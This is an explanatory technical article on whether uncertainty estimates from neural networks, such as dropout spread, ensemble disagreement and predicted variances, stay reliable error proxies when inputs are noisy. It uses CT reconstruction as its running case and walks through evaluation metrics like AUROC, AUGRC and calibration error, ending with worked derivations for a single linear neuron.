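# Do uncertainty estimates in deep learning stay reliable when the input is noisy?

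## Noise, uncertainty scores and error proxies

Uncertainty quantification methods in deep learning give each prediction of a neural network a score that should be higher when the prediction is less trustworthy. Users usually can't check a prediction because they don't know the correct answer, so they rely on the score. Much of the research on these scores uses clean data, but inputs in practice are often noisy, blurred or incomplete, and a score that works on clean data may not work on them.

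A computed tomography (CT) scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and software turns the measurements into an image. In some applications, such as dental imaging, the scanner cannot cover every angle. Oala, Heiß and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting failure modes in image reconstructions with interval neural network uncertainty*, studied this problem with 2,580 CT images from ten patients, leaving a 30-degree wedge out of the simulated measurements. A classical formula called filtered backprojection produced a first image with artefacts and missing edges, and a neural network then repaired it. They also computed a map the same size as the repaired image, in which large values mark the pixels where the repair is doubtful.

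The true error at a pixel is the difference between the network's output and the real value. The researchers knew this error because they had started from complete scans, but in a hospital nobody knows it. A radiologist who reads the uncertainty map as a guide to where the image is wrong is using the uncertainty score as an error proxy, a stand-in for the unknown error. *Interval Neural Networks* (Oala, Heiss and colleagues, 2020) used the term a year earlier and warned that low uncertainty does not necessarily mean low error.

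### The measurement model

Papers on image reconstruction describe the situation with one equation:

y = Ax + η

Here x is the true image, written as a list of n numbers, one per pixel. A is a matrix with m rows and n columns that describes the measuring device: each row turns the image into one measurement. For CT, A is a version of the Radon transform, which adds up the image along straight lines as an X-ray does. For magnetic resonance imaging it is a Fourier transform with some of its rows missing. The Greek letter η (eta) is the noise, one random number per measurement, and y is the list of m measurements that comes out. (The 2020 paper swaps the letters x and y.)

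Reconstructing x from y is difficult because the noise η is unknown and because A may not contain enough information. If a wedge of angles is missing, for example, quite different images can fit the same measurements almost equally well. This second problem remains even when the noise is zero. In one of their CT experiments, Oala and colleagues added no noise, and the reconstructions still had artefacts, especially at vertical edges.

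The network Φ takes z, the first image that the classical formula computes from y, and outputs Φ(z). Each pixel's uncertainty score is given by u(z). A user wants u(z) to be large where the error |x − Φ(z)| is large. The notation also covers a network that classifies photographs, in which case A is the identity, z is the noisy photograph, and an error is a wrong label.

### Kinds of noise

Additive noise enters the equation through η. Experiments usually use Gaussian noise, where every value comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, whatever the image shows. Cameras produce something like it in low light. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) includes Gaussian, shot and impulse noise in ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted photographs with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Shot noise arises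 because light comes in discrete particles. Impulse noise, a coloured version of salt-and-pepper specks, can come from bit errors. Only Gaussian noise is independent of the image, since shot noise grows with brightness and impulse noise overwrites pixels instead of adding to them. The three still belong together because none of them has a spatial pattern.

Structured noise has a pattern. An out-of-focus lens or a moving camera blurs the picture, which is equivalent to changing A. Missing angles delete rows from A. JPEG compression removes fine detail and adds artefacts. A foreign object changes x itself, which Oala and colleagues imitated by pasting the silhouette of a dove into their test scans. Structured errors can be harder to recognise than random specks because they can look like anatomy, and Oala and colleagues note that artefacts in reconstructed signals tend to blend in with the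 rest. Random and structured noise can also occur together. ImageNet-C stores its pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even its Gaussian-noise images are slightly affected by compression.

Noise differs from a perturbation computed to fool a particular network. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish average performance on naturally occurring corruptions from performance under the worst small change an attacker could find. A network or a score may do well on one measure and badly on the other.

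The reliability of an uncertainty score also depends on when the noise appears. If the training data contain it, the network can learn how large an error such noise tends to cause, and the score can reflect that. If the noise appears only in use, reliability depends on how the score extrapolates. ImageNet-C tests extrapolation, and its creators ask researchers not to train on its corruptions. They cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other blurs. In an intermediate case, the type of noise is familiar but its strength is new. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, 2025) examines this case by training clothing classifiers with the noise level fixed at 0.1 and testing them at levels up to 0.3.

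### How a network produces a score

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) review several dozen methods in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. Knowing five basic approaches is enough to follow most of the evidence on noise.

Softmax confidence is the uncertainty score that needs the least computation. A classifier's last step, softmax, turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one, giving a probability p for each class. The largest probability is the confidence, and one minus the confidence can serve as the score. An alternative is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which uses all the probabilities. With ten classes, it runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to about 2.3, when the ten share it equally. Both scores need almost no extra computation, but softmax can assign a probability of 1 to a class at a point far from all the training data. *Dropout as a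 Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates this with a sketch of a two-class problem.

Gal and Ghahramani proposed Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random units of the network at every training step and is normally disabled after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on. The user runs the same input through the network T times, each time with different units off, and takes the average output as the prediction and the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty score. Oala and colleagues used 128 passes per CT image. The method's justification is that it approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of a single setting. Gal and Ghahramani's full variance formula also adds a constant for the noise in the outputs. Since this constant is the same for every input, only the spread can change when an input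 gets worse.

A deep ensemble combines several separately trained networks and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train networks of the same design on the same data, but with different random starting weights and data orders. They recommend using five networks and averaging their predictions. When the task is to predict a number, each network outputs a mean and a variance. The ensemble's variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means.

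The mean-and-variance network can also work alone, and some papers call it ProbOut. Nobody supplies correct answers for the variance σ² during training. The loss function does the work instead. For a target t and a predicted mean μ, it is

½ log σ² + (t − μ)² / (2σ²)

A small σ² greatly increases the loss from any large error, while a large σ² increases the loss through the logarithm. For a given error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so over many similar inputs σ² settles near their typical squared error. The score is σ, and computing it takes a single pass. However, the variance output has to be part of the training, where it can reduce accuracy. Pace, De Nunzio and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Mapping from 3D Keypoints to Anatomical Landmarks for Markerless Biomechanics*, estimate the positions of anatomical landmarks on a moving body. Their average error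 was 21.14 mm without a variance output and 25.51 mm with one.

An interval neural network replaces single weights and biases with ranges. Oala and colleagues start from a trained network, put a range around its parameters and train the ends of the ranges. Their loss penalizes targets that fall outside the output range, and it also penalizes width, since otherwise the ranges would grow until they covered every target. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper bound for every pixel, and the original prediction always lies between them. The distance between the bounds is the uncertainty score, which takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes.

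### Uncertainty from the data and from the model

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise inherent in the observations, which collecting more training examples does not remove. For example, a photograph of a blank wall gives few clues to how far away the wall is, however many walls the network has seen. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which model fits the data, and more data does reduce it. A predicted variance is meant to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, while the spread of predictions across dropout passes, or of the means in an ensemble, is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Softmax confidence and interval width do not separate the two.

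Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. Kendall and Gal trained a network to estimate depth from single photographs in one dataset, Make3D, and then tested it on indoor scenes from another, NYUv2. The average aleatoric variance barely changed, from 0.485 to 0.461, while the epistemic variance rose from 2.78 to 4.87. They conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on data unlike the training set. Their classification results support this less clearly. When a network trained to label road scenes was given the indoor pictures, its aleatoric entropy more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, though the epistemic measure rose almost ninefold.

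Noisy inputs can involve both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The randomness of the noise suggests aleatoric uncertainty, but if the noise appears only in use, part of the uncertainty is epistemic because the network has never met such inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention and point out that the same variability can fall on either side, depending on the class of models and the features. A score's label is therefore not a good reason to trust it under noise.

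### What a proxy has to do when the input gets worse

When inputs are corrupted, a good error proxy must give higher scores to predictions with larger errors within each noise level. Its scores must also rise as errors grow from one noise level to the next.

An uncertainty score can rank errors correctly at each noise level without rising as the noise increases, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose three predictions have errors of 1, 2 and 3 on clean inputs and 4, 5 and 6 on noisy ones, and the scores are 1, 2 and 3 both times. The ranking is perfect at each level, but a user who sets a warning for scores above 3.5 never gets one, even though every error on the noisy inputs exceeds 3.5. If the score is instead just the noise level σ, the same for every input, it rises with the noise but can't identify the worst prediction in a batch. Ranking is enough for discarding the worst tenth of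 a recording, but deciding whether to trust a scan at all requires a score that rises with the noise.

Pace and colleagues tested whether their dropout score still ranks predictions by error when the input is noisy. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 30 mm to the body keypoints that their network receives, and the mean error grew by 15 percent, from 25.70 to 29.45 mm. The rank correlation between the score and the error (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) stayed between 0.592 and 0.597, so the noise barely affected the ranking. But they chose not to interpret the absolute size of the score, so their results don't show whether it grew with the error.

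The other requirement, stated most clearly by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), is that predictions should become more uncertain as inputs move away from the training data, assuming that accuracy falls. That condition matters because a score that rises under harmless noise is a false alarm. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) comes close to testing this in an experiment where the task is to find the object in a picture that a sentence refers to. As noise in the picture or the text increased, performance fell and the estimated uncertainty rose. But the noise was added only to the stage that estimates uncertainty, while the object predictions still came from the clean inputs. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the score reacts to noise than that it rises with the predictor's own errors.

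There is also a mathematical reason to expect a rise. *DnNP* (2026) treats neural processes, networks that predict an unknown function together with a variance, and derives the best possible prediction when the input is noisy. Noise in the input passes through the function into the output, so the best prediction has a larger variance than it would for an exact input. A model that treats the noisy input as exact and keeps its variance fixed cannot match it. For small noise the shortfall, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard distance between probability distributions), is about

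τ⁴ ‖∇f‖⁴ / (4σ_y⁴)

where τ is the remaining uncertainty about the input, ∇f the slope of the true function and σ_y the model's fixed output noise. Doubling τ multiplies the shortfall by sixteen. Where the function is flat the shortfall vanishes at this order, which fits the proviso about harmless noise: if the input barely affects the answer, the score has little reason to move.

Unreliable uncertainty scores do more damage on degraded inputs than on clean ones. On clean data, errors are rarer, and Ovadia and colleagues note that developers with enough labelled examples can compare confidence with accuracy and correct the mismatch. That correction can fail under even a mild change in the inputs, and fresh labels are seldom available once a model is in use. In practice, the scores are mainly used to decide which cases a person should review. Gal and Ghahramani give the example of a post office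 that sends unclear zip codes to a human sorter. If the model misreads a smudged zip code but gives it a low uncertainty score, no one checks it. In the CT case, the radiologist would have an image with more errors than usual, some of them resembling real tissue, and an uncertainty map that marks none of them.

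## How the reliability of a score under noise is measured

Most tests of an uncertainty score under noise are severity sweeps. The tester trains a model, freezes it, and runs it on several copies of one test set, each more corrupted than the last. With additive noise, the copies might have σ = 0, 0.05, 0.1 and so on. The tester adds the corruption to labelled data, so the correct answers are still known, and both the model's errors and its uncertainty scores can be measured at every level.

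Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types of corruption at five severities to ImageNet and to CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, producing 80 corrupted versions of each dataset. They plotted accuracy and calibration at each severity, with a box showing the spread over the 16 types. For handwritten digits, they rotated the digit or shifted it sideways, a little further at each step.

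When the model is frozen for a noise test, its calibration and the settings of the score have to be frozen too. In a sweep of 15 corruptions at five severities, *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) uses no corrupted pictures to fit the classifier, calibrate it or choose a setting of the score. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured how much better a score can look when this rule is relaxed. They combined a classifier's confidence with a check on how far the prediction changes under mild edits such as a small rotation or blur. When they tuned the combination on labelled pictures with the same corruption as the test, the check improved error detection on noisy pictures by 0.13, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they tuned it only on clean pictures, the gain was 0.009. The smaller figure is the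 relevant one for a model in use, because fresh labels are scarce there.

Testing a score under many conditions can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* uses the same trained classifier and set of photographs in all 75 conditions, and warns against treating them as independent repetitions. If a score beats another in 60 of the 75, a single lucky training run could explain all 60 results. Averaging over conditions can also hide differences between them. Across all corruptions, Kalita and Singh's consistency score detected errors slightly less well than softmax confidence. On noise alone, it clearly beat the margin (the gap between the network's two highest outputs, which is closely related to confidence), but it did worse on blur.

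### Comparing the score with the size of the error

The simplest summary of a sweep is a plot of the mean score against σ:

ū(σ) = (1/N) Σ u(zᵢ)

Here z₁ to z_N are the test inputs with noise of strength σ. Plotting the mean score against σ next to the same plot for the mean error shows whether the two rise together, but not which predictions are bad. The heights of the curves are also hard to compare across methods. Oala and colleagues drew such a plot in 2020 with interval width for one method and standard deviation for two others, and an interval 0.2 wide implies something different about the error than a standard deviation of 0.2 does.

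The correlation with the absolute error uses the individual predictions. With eᵢ = |xᵢ − Φ(zᵢ)| for the error and bars for averages, it is

r = Σ (uᵢ − ū)(eᵢ − ē) / √( Σ (uᵢ − ū)² · Σ (eᵢ − ē)² )

and runs from −1 to 1. The rank correlation that Pace and colleagues used is the same formula applied to positions in the ordering. Multiplying every score by ten leaves r unchanged, so a score can correlate perfectly with the error and still be ten times too small.

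In a sweep, r also depends on whether the tester computes it at each noise level or throws all the levels together. Take six predictions with errors from 1 to 6, and two invented scores:

| | Clean | Clean | Clean | Noisy | Noisy | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Score A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Score B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Score A ranks the noisy inputs in exactly the reverse order of their errors, even though its pooled correlation is 0.77, which most papers would report as a success. Someone who used the score to choose one noisy case to recheck would pick the one with the smallest error. The pooled correlation is high because the noisy inputs have larger errors and larger scores than the clean ones.

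Score B, the example from the previous section, ranks errors perfectly at each noise level but doesn't rise with the noise. Its pooled correlation is only 0.48. An alarm set at 2.5 flags the error of 3 on clean inputs but misses the errors of 4 and 5 on noisy ones. A tester needs both the correlation and the mean score at each noise level to find the faults in scores A and B. Score A's correlation is −1 on noisy inputs, and score B's mean stays at 2 while the mean error rises from 2 to 5.

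For images, r can be computed across the pixels of one image or across whole images. The two can give different results, because an uncertainty map may correctly mark the worst pixels in every scan and still have the same average on a ruined scan as on a good one.

Oala and colleagues computed r over the pixels of each CT image and then divided it by the image's mean squared error (MSE). They call the result the performance-weighted correlation coefficient:

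PWCC = corr(|Φ(z) − x|, u) / MSE

Oala and colleagues divided the correlation by the MSE to avoid rewarding a poor network, which can produce a strong correlation despite having large errors and high uncertainty everywhere. But r can never exceed 1, while the MSE can easily differ by a factor of ten between two networks, so the result mostly measures accuracy. A network with a correlation of 0.5 and an MSE of 0.001 gets 500, while one with a correlation of 0.9 and an MSE of 0.01 gets 90, although its uncertainty score is a far better guide to its errors. In their own comparison, the predicted-variance network's coefficient was roughly a twelfth of the others', mostly because its MSE was about nine times theirs.

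The coefficient also depends on how pixels are scaled. Storing them as values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides it by 65,025. When the correlation is negative, the weighting reverses, so a correlation of −0.5 gives an accurate network a lower coefficient than an inaccurate one. In tests across noise severities, the coefficient falls whenever noise raises the MSE, even if the correlation stays the same. Reporting r and the MSE side by side avoids these problems.

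### Ranking right and wrong predictions

In classification an error is a yes-or-no matter, and the usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. For error detection it equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one:

AUROC = P(u_wrong > u_right) + ½ P(u_wrong = u_right)

An AUROC of 0.5 means the score separates correct from incorrect predictions no better than chance. Like r, the AUROC does not depend on the scale of the score, nor does it depend on the number of errors.

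Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object to comparing models by AUROC, because each model makes different errors and is therefore scored on a different test. A change in training that adds many obvious mistakes can raise the AUROC while making the system worse. In one of their comparisons, on clean CIFAR images, ConfidNet, which trains an extra output to predict confidence, had a better AUROC than the confidence from Monte Carlo dropout. But dropout had also made the classifier more accurate, and it scored better than ConfidNet on a measure that combines accuracy with the quality of the confidence estimates.

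That measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). It treats the score as a filter that accepts confident predictions and rejects the rest. The literature calls the accepted share "coverage", a word that this report keeps for intervals, so "accepted share" has to do here. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the usual definition of the risk,

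risk = E[ℓ · a] / E[a]

where a is 1 for an accepted prediction and 0 for a rejected one, and the loss ℓ is typically 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk is then just the error rate among accepted predictions. As the filter loosens, the accepted share grows and the risk traces a curve. For N predictions sorted from most to least confident, the area under it is

AURC = (1/N) Σₖ (errors among the k most confident) / k

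with k running from 1 to N. Lower is better. Jaeger and colleagues recommended it as the main measure for failure detection.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found a serious flaw in the AURC: dividing by k gives too much weight to errors among the most confident predictions. With 20 predictions ranked by confidence, an error in first place adds 0.180 to the AURC, while an error in tenth place adds 0.038. A classifier with errors in places 1, 19 and 20 makes fewer errors than one with errors in places 11 to 14, and has a better AUROC (0.67 against 0.63). But its AURC is much worse (0.188 against 0.108) because its most confident prediction is wrong.

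Traub and colleagues found the same reversal between two real scores on CIFAR-10. The confident "mistakes" turned out to be pictures with ambiguous or wrong labels, so the AURC was partly measuring faults in the test set. Their replacement, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), divides by N instead of k. This gives the share of all predictions that are both wrong and accepted, averaged over every setting of the filter. With acc for accuracy, it works out as

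AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

The formula means that the AUGRC is half the chance that, of two predictions drawn at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. The AUGRC is 0.054 and 0.080 for the two imaginary classifiers, which ranks them correctly.

Neither area alone can show that noise has degraded a score. If the AUROC stays at 0.9 while accuracy falls from 95 to 60 percent, the AUGRC rises about seventeenfold, from 0.006 to 0.104, even though the score separates right from wrong predictions as well as before. The AUGRC measures how many errors will go undetected at a given noise level. Checking whether the score itself has deteriorated requires both the AUROC and the accuracy at each level.

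### Checking probabilities and intervals

None of the ranking measures checks whether predictions with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. The expected calibration error does. It sorts predictions into groups B_s of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₛ (|B_s| / N) · |acc(B_s) − conf(B_s)|

The ECE depends on where the group boundaries fall. Errors can also cancel inside a group. For example, a group with 80 percent confidence may contain equal numbers of sharp and noisy pictures. If the model classifies all the sharp ones and 60 percent of the noisy ones correctly, the group's accuracy is also 80 percent and its gap is zero. This cancellation is a reason to compute the ECE separately at each severity.

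A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model which ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies has perfect calibration. With ten equally common classes, it would report 10 percent confidence for every input and have an ECE of zero at every noise level. ECE also hides whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because the formula uses the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Kalita and Singh trained one classifier so briefly that it was right 79 percent of the time with an average confidence of 26 percent, so its ECE must be at least 0.53. A classifier that was right 26 percent of the time with an average confidence of 79 percent could have the same ECE and would be far more dangerous.

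The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth. For K classes, with yₖ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, each prediction gets

Brier = (1/K) Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected result by giving the true probabilities, so always returning the class frequencies no longer wins. Its average splits into three parts: uncertainty − resolution + reliability. The split is easiest to see for the single question of whether a prediction is right. Let group s hold a share wₛ of the predictions, all with confidence cₛ, let oₛ be the fraction of them that are right, and let ō be the fraction right overall. Then

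uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

resolution = Σₛ wₛ (oₛ − ō)²

reliability = Σₛ wₛ (cₛ − oₛ)²

Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. Resolution, the useful part, is how much the groups differ in accuracy. Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty for miscalibration.

Suppose noise has reduced accuracy to 50 percent. The model gives half its predictions a confidence of 0.95, and 80 percent of them are right. It gives the other half 0.55, and 20 percent of them are right. The uncertainty (0.25) minus the resolution (0.09) plus the reliability (0.0725) gives a total of 0.2325. Giving every prediction a confidence of 0.5 would be useless, but its total would be only slightly worse, at 0.25. The total therefore doesn't show that the model's confidence separates good predictions from bad ones quite well but is too high. Someone with labelled noisy examples could correct the excess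 confidence.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is another proper scoring rule and uses only the probability given to the correct answer:

NLL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ)

For a network that predicts a variance, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the training loss from the previous section plus a constant. Ovadia and colleagues note that the NLL overemphasizes very small probabilities, while the Brier score is insensitive to rare events. If the predicted probability of the correct class falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the NLL rises from 4.6 to 9.2, but the squared error for that class rises only from 0.980 to 0.9998. A few confident mistakes on noisy inputs can therefore dominate an average NLL. Both rules score probabilities, so they don't apply directly to the width of an interval. They also mix calibration with ranking, which Traub and colleagues consider a drawback when the purpose is to catch errors.

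Intervals have their own pair of measures. With lower and upper ends lᵢ and hᵢ,

coverage = (number of cases with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ hᵢ) / N

width = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ − lᵢ)

Neither coverage nor width is enough on its own to evaluate intervals. An interval that spans all possible values, for example, has 100 percent coverage. Even with both measures, deciding whether 95 percent coverage at width 4 is better than 90 percent at width 3 still requires a judgement. The two measures also don't show whether the wide intervals belong to the large errors, since intervals of one fixed width can reach exactly the desired coverage and be useless for finding a bad prediction.

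Intervals with an average coverage of 90 percent may have 99 percent coverage on clean inputs and 81 percent on noisy ones. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this as the difference between marginal coverage, which holds on average, and conditional coverage, which holds for each kind of input. Conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from held-out labelled examples, guarantees only marginal coverage. The guarantee also assumes that the held-out and test examples are interchangeable, and they aren't if only the test inputs are noisy. So coverage, like the ECE, has to be measured separately at each noise level in the sweep.

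### A corrupted input is not always a wrong prediction

Some papers test whether a score separates corrupted inputs from clean ones. *GEM-FI* (2026) does this with CIFAR-10 images at five levels of corruption and comments that uncertainty need not rise when the corruption is mild, since the model can still find enough evidence for a confident answer. If that answer is right, a user wants low uncertainty, but this test counts it as a miss.

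A score can detect corruption perfectly but barely detect errors, or the other way round. Suppose a model gets 5 of 100 clean pictures wrong and 8 of 100 slightly noisy ones. A score of 1 for every noisy picture and 0 for every clean one has an AUROC of 1 for detecting corruption but only 0.56 for detecting errors, where chance is 0.5. A score of 1 for the 13 wrong predictions and 0 for the rest has an AUROC of 1 for detecting errors and about 0.52 for detecting corruption.

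If the noise increases until the model misclassifies 60 of the 100 noisy pictures, the noise detector's AUROC for errors rises to 0.81. On the noisy pictures alone, its AUROC is 0.5, because it still doesn't distinguish one noisy picture from another. Mixing clean and badly corrupted inputs in one test therefore makes a noise detector look like an error detector.

Jaeger and colleagues make this criticism of research on out-of-distribution detection in general, which tries to recognize inputs unlike the training data. Papers in that field usually state that their purpose is to catch a classifier's failures, but they test against labels for outliers instead of failures. With corrupted images, it also isn't clear how much blur makes an image an outlier. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that outliers and failures don't always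 coincide in practice. Networks outlined organs and lesions well in some scans from unfamiliar sources and failed on several from the familiar source.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise the same practice, but their concern is detecting unfamiliar inputs. They argue that a classifier's uncertainty can't reveal whether an input came from a different source, because it is only about which of the known labels fits. A network trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog. This is a fundamental defect for someone who wants to find unfamiliar inputs. It matters less for noisy inputs, because their correct label is still among the known ones and uncertainty about the label is close to what the user wants to know.

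*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on models that make predictions from tables of data, uses a separate quantity for each task. One, λ, grows when the inputs differ from trusted data, whether or not the difference does any harm. The other is a drop in confidence:

μ = (mean probability of the correct label on trusted data) − (mean confidence on new data)

μ needs no labels for the new data, and under the paper's assumptions it tracks the loss of accuracy. One of those assumptions is that the model's confidence on fully shifted data reflects how often it is right on that data. If noise makes a model wrong but leaves it just as confident, μ stays near zero, so it can't replace a sweep on labelled data.

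### Benchmarks for failure detection

Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts, a benchmark based on the failure label. It includes the 15 standard corruptions at five severities on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, along with milder and stranger changes such as new animal breeds, tissue slides from other hospitals and classes absent from training. It also compares methods from four research communities, each of which had previously compared its methods mostly with others from the same community. None of the methods beat plain softmax confidence across the whole range of tests.

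A rounding error that the same researchers noticed may partly explain why earlier papers reached other conclusions. When a network's confidence is very high, ordinary 32-bit precision can round the softmax probability to exactly 1, so predictions that differed in confidence become ties. On clean CIFAR-10 images, switching to 64-bit numbers raised one network's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95. A difference that large could easily make a new method look better than the baseline.

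Traub and colleagues reran the FD-Shifts comparison with the AUGRC in place of the AURC. The top three of 13 scores changed on five of the six datasets, so which score ranks best can depend on which of these two similar formulas is used. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, use both measures and report groups of scores with no statistically significant difference between them, rather than a single best score. Simple probability scores were best at detecting misclassified pictures. The best scores for detecting pictures from other datasets were often different, and included some based on the geometry of the network's internal features.

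Medical researchers have begun to test scores the same way. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports AUROC for detecting errors and AURC. It fits its combined scores on half of the test patients from one source, then evaluates them on the other half and on patients from outside hospitals, so no data from the outside hospitals is used for fitting.

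Software has made it easier to report several measures at once. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents a library with 26 metrics and 12 ready-made sets of corrupted or otherwise altered images. Because different metrics are best at different points in training, the library can save a separate copy of the network for each one. The choice of metric can therefore affect which network gets tested. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend using several metrics, since good calibration on clean data is a weak predictor of behaviour on changed data. They also want comparisons to use equal amounts of computation. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much training as one network, so a fair test would compare it with a single network given the same total computation.

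## What the mathematics says about dropout, ensembles and Bayesian networks

Noise in the input raises a network's error and may also raise its uncertainty score, but the two need not rise by similar amounts. For a single linear neuron, a few lines of algebra give both changes exactly. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its output is w · x = Σ wⱼxⱼ. Suppose this output is exactly right on clean inputs, and then add independent noise ηⱼ, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to every input. The output becomes w · x + w · η. The error is w · η, and its average square is

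σ² Σ wⱼ²

With weights w = (1, −1), input x = (2, 1) and σ = 0.5, the correct output is 1 and the mean squared error is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. A score that estimates the squared error should therefore rise by about 0.5.

### Dropout

Now apply Monte Carlo dropout to the neuron's inputs. Each pass sets every input to zero with probability p and divides the surviving inputs by 1 − p, which keeps the average output the same. In effect, dropout multiplies each input by a random number with mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p), and *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) treats it as multiplicative noise of this kind. The variance of the output across passes is

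p/(1 − p) · Σ xⱼ²wⱼ²

Both this formula and the one for the error come from Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, who used them to explain how noise during training restrains a model's weights. When the input itself is noisy, xⱼ becomes xⱼ + ηⱼ, whose average square is xⱼ² + σ². The average dropout variance is then

p/(1 − p) · (Σ xⱼ²wⱼ² + σ² Σ wⱼ²)

The score includes the error term multiplied by p/(1 − p), which is one ninth at a dropout rate of 0.1. When the squared error rises from 0 to 0.5, the score rises only from 5/9 = 0.556 to 5.5/9 = 0.611.

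A higher dropout rate doesn't solve the problem. At p = 0.5 the factor is 1 and the score rises by the full 0.5, to 5.5, but it was already 5 on the clean input, where the error was zero. The relative increase is 10 percent at every dropout rate, so rescaling the scores can't improve it either. This is because dropout disturbs each input in proportion to its size, whereas additive noise disturbs large and small inputs equally.

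These are averages over many noise draws, and the dropout score can be misleading for a single input. Noise of (0.5, 0.5) cancels out in the neuron, so the error is 0, but the score rises to 0.944. Noise of (−0.5, 0.5) produces a squared error of 1 but lowers the score to 0.5. Over all Gaussian draws at σ = 0.5, the correlation between the dropout variance and the squared error is only 0.15.

### Ensembles

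An ensemble's disagreement is the variance of its members' outputs, and Gillis and Trappenberg point out that this spread is across members at one fixed input. All the members receive the same noise, which can therefore affect their disagreement only where their weights differ. On average, noise adds

σ² Σ Var(wⱼ)

to the disagreement, where Var(wⱼ) is the variance of weight j across the members.

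An ensemble of two members with weights (1.1, −0.9) and (0.9, −1.1) has average weights of (1, −1), so it makes the same predictions and errors as the single neuron. On the clean input, the members output 1.3 and 0.7, so their disagreement, the variance of their outputs, is 0.090. Each weight has a variance of 0.01 across the members, so noise adds 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 and raises the disagreement to 0.095. This increase in the uncertainty score is one percent of the increase in squared error.

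The direction of the disagreement matters as well. Both members compute the difference between the inputs, x₁ − x₂, but one adds a tenth of their sum and the other subtracts it. These terms cancel in the ensemble's prediction, so noise causes errors only by changing the difference, while the disagreement depends only on the sum. With independent Gaussian noise of equal strength on both inputs, the sum and the difference are statistically independent, so at a fixed noise level the disagreement carries no information about the error. Other pairs of members would disagree in a more useful direction, but ensemble training doesn't ensure this.

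Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, make the corresponding point about large networks that replace engineering simulations. Neither dropout spread nor ensemble disagreement involves an explicit comparison with the training inputs, so neither is sure to rise on unfamiliar ones. If the members of an ensemble converge to very similar solutions, the score is low even when their shared prediction is wrong. (The width of an interval neural network follows a different rule, because it depends on the size of the inputs.)

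### Nonlinear networks and predicted variances

In a nonlinear network, the slope of the output with respect to each input replaces the weights. For small noise, the squared error is about σ² times the sum of the squared slopes, and an ensemble captures roughly σ² times the variance of those slopes across its members, plus a correction for curvature. Dropout usually acts on hidden layers, so the spread of its predictions depends on how the noise has changed the hidden units.

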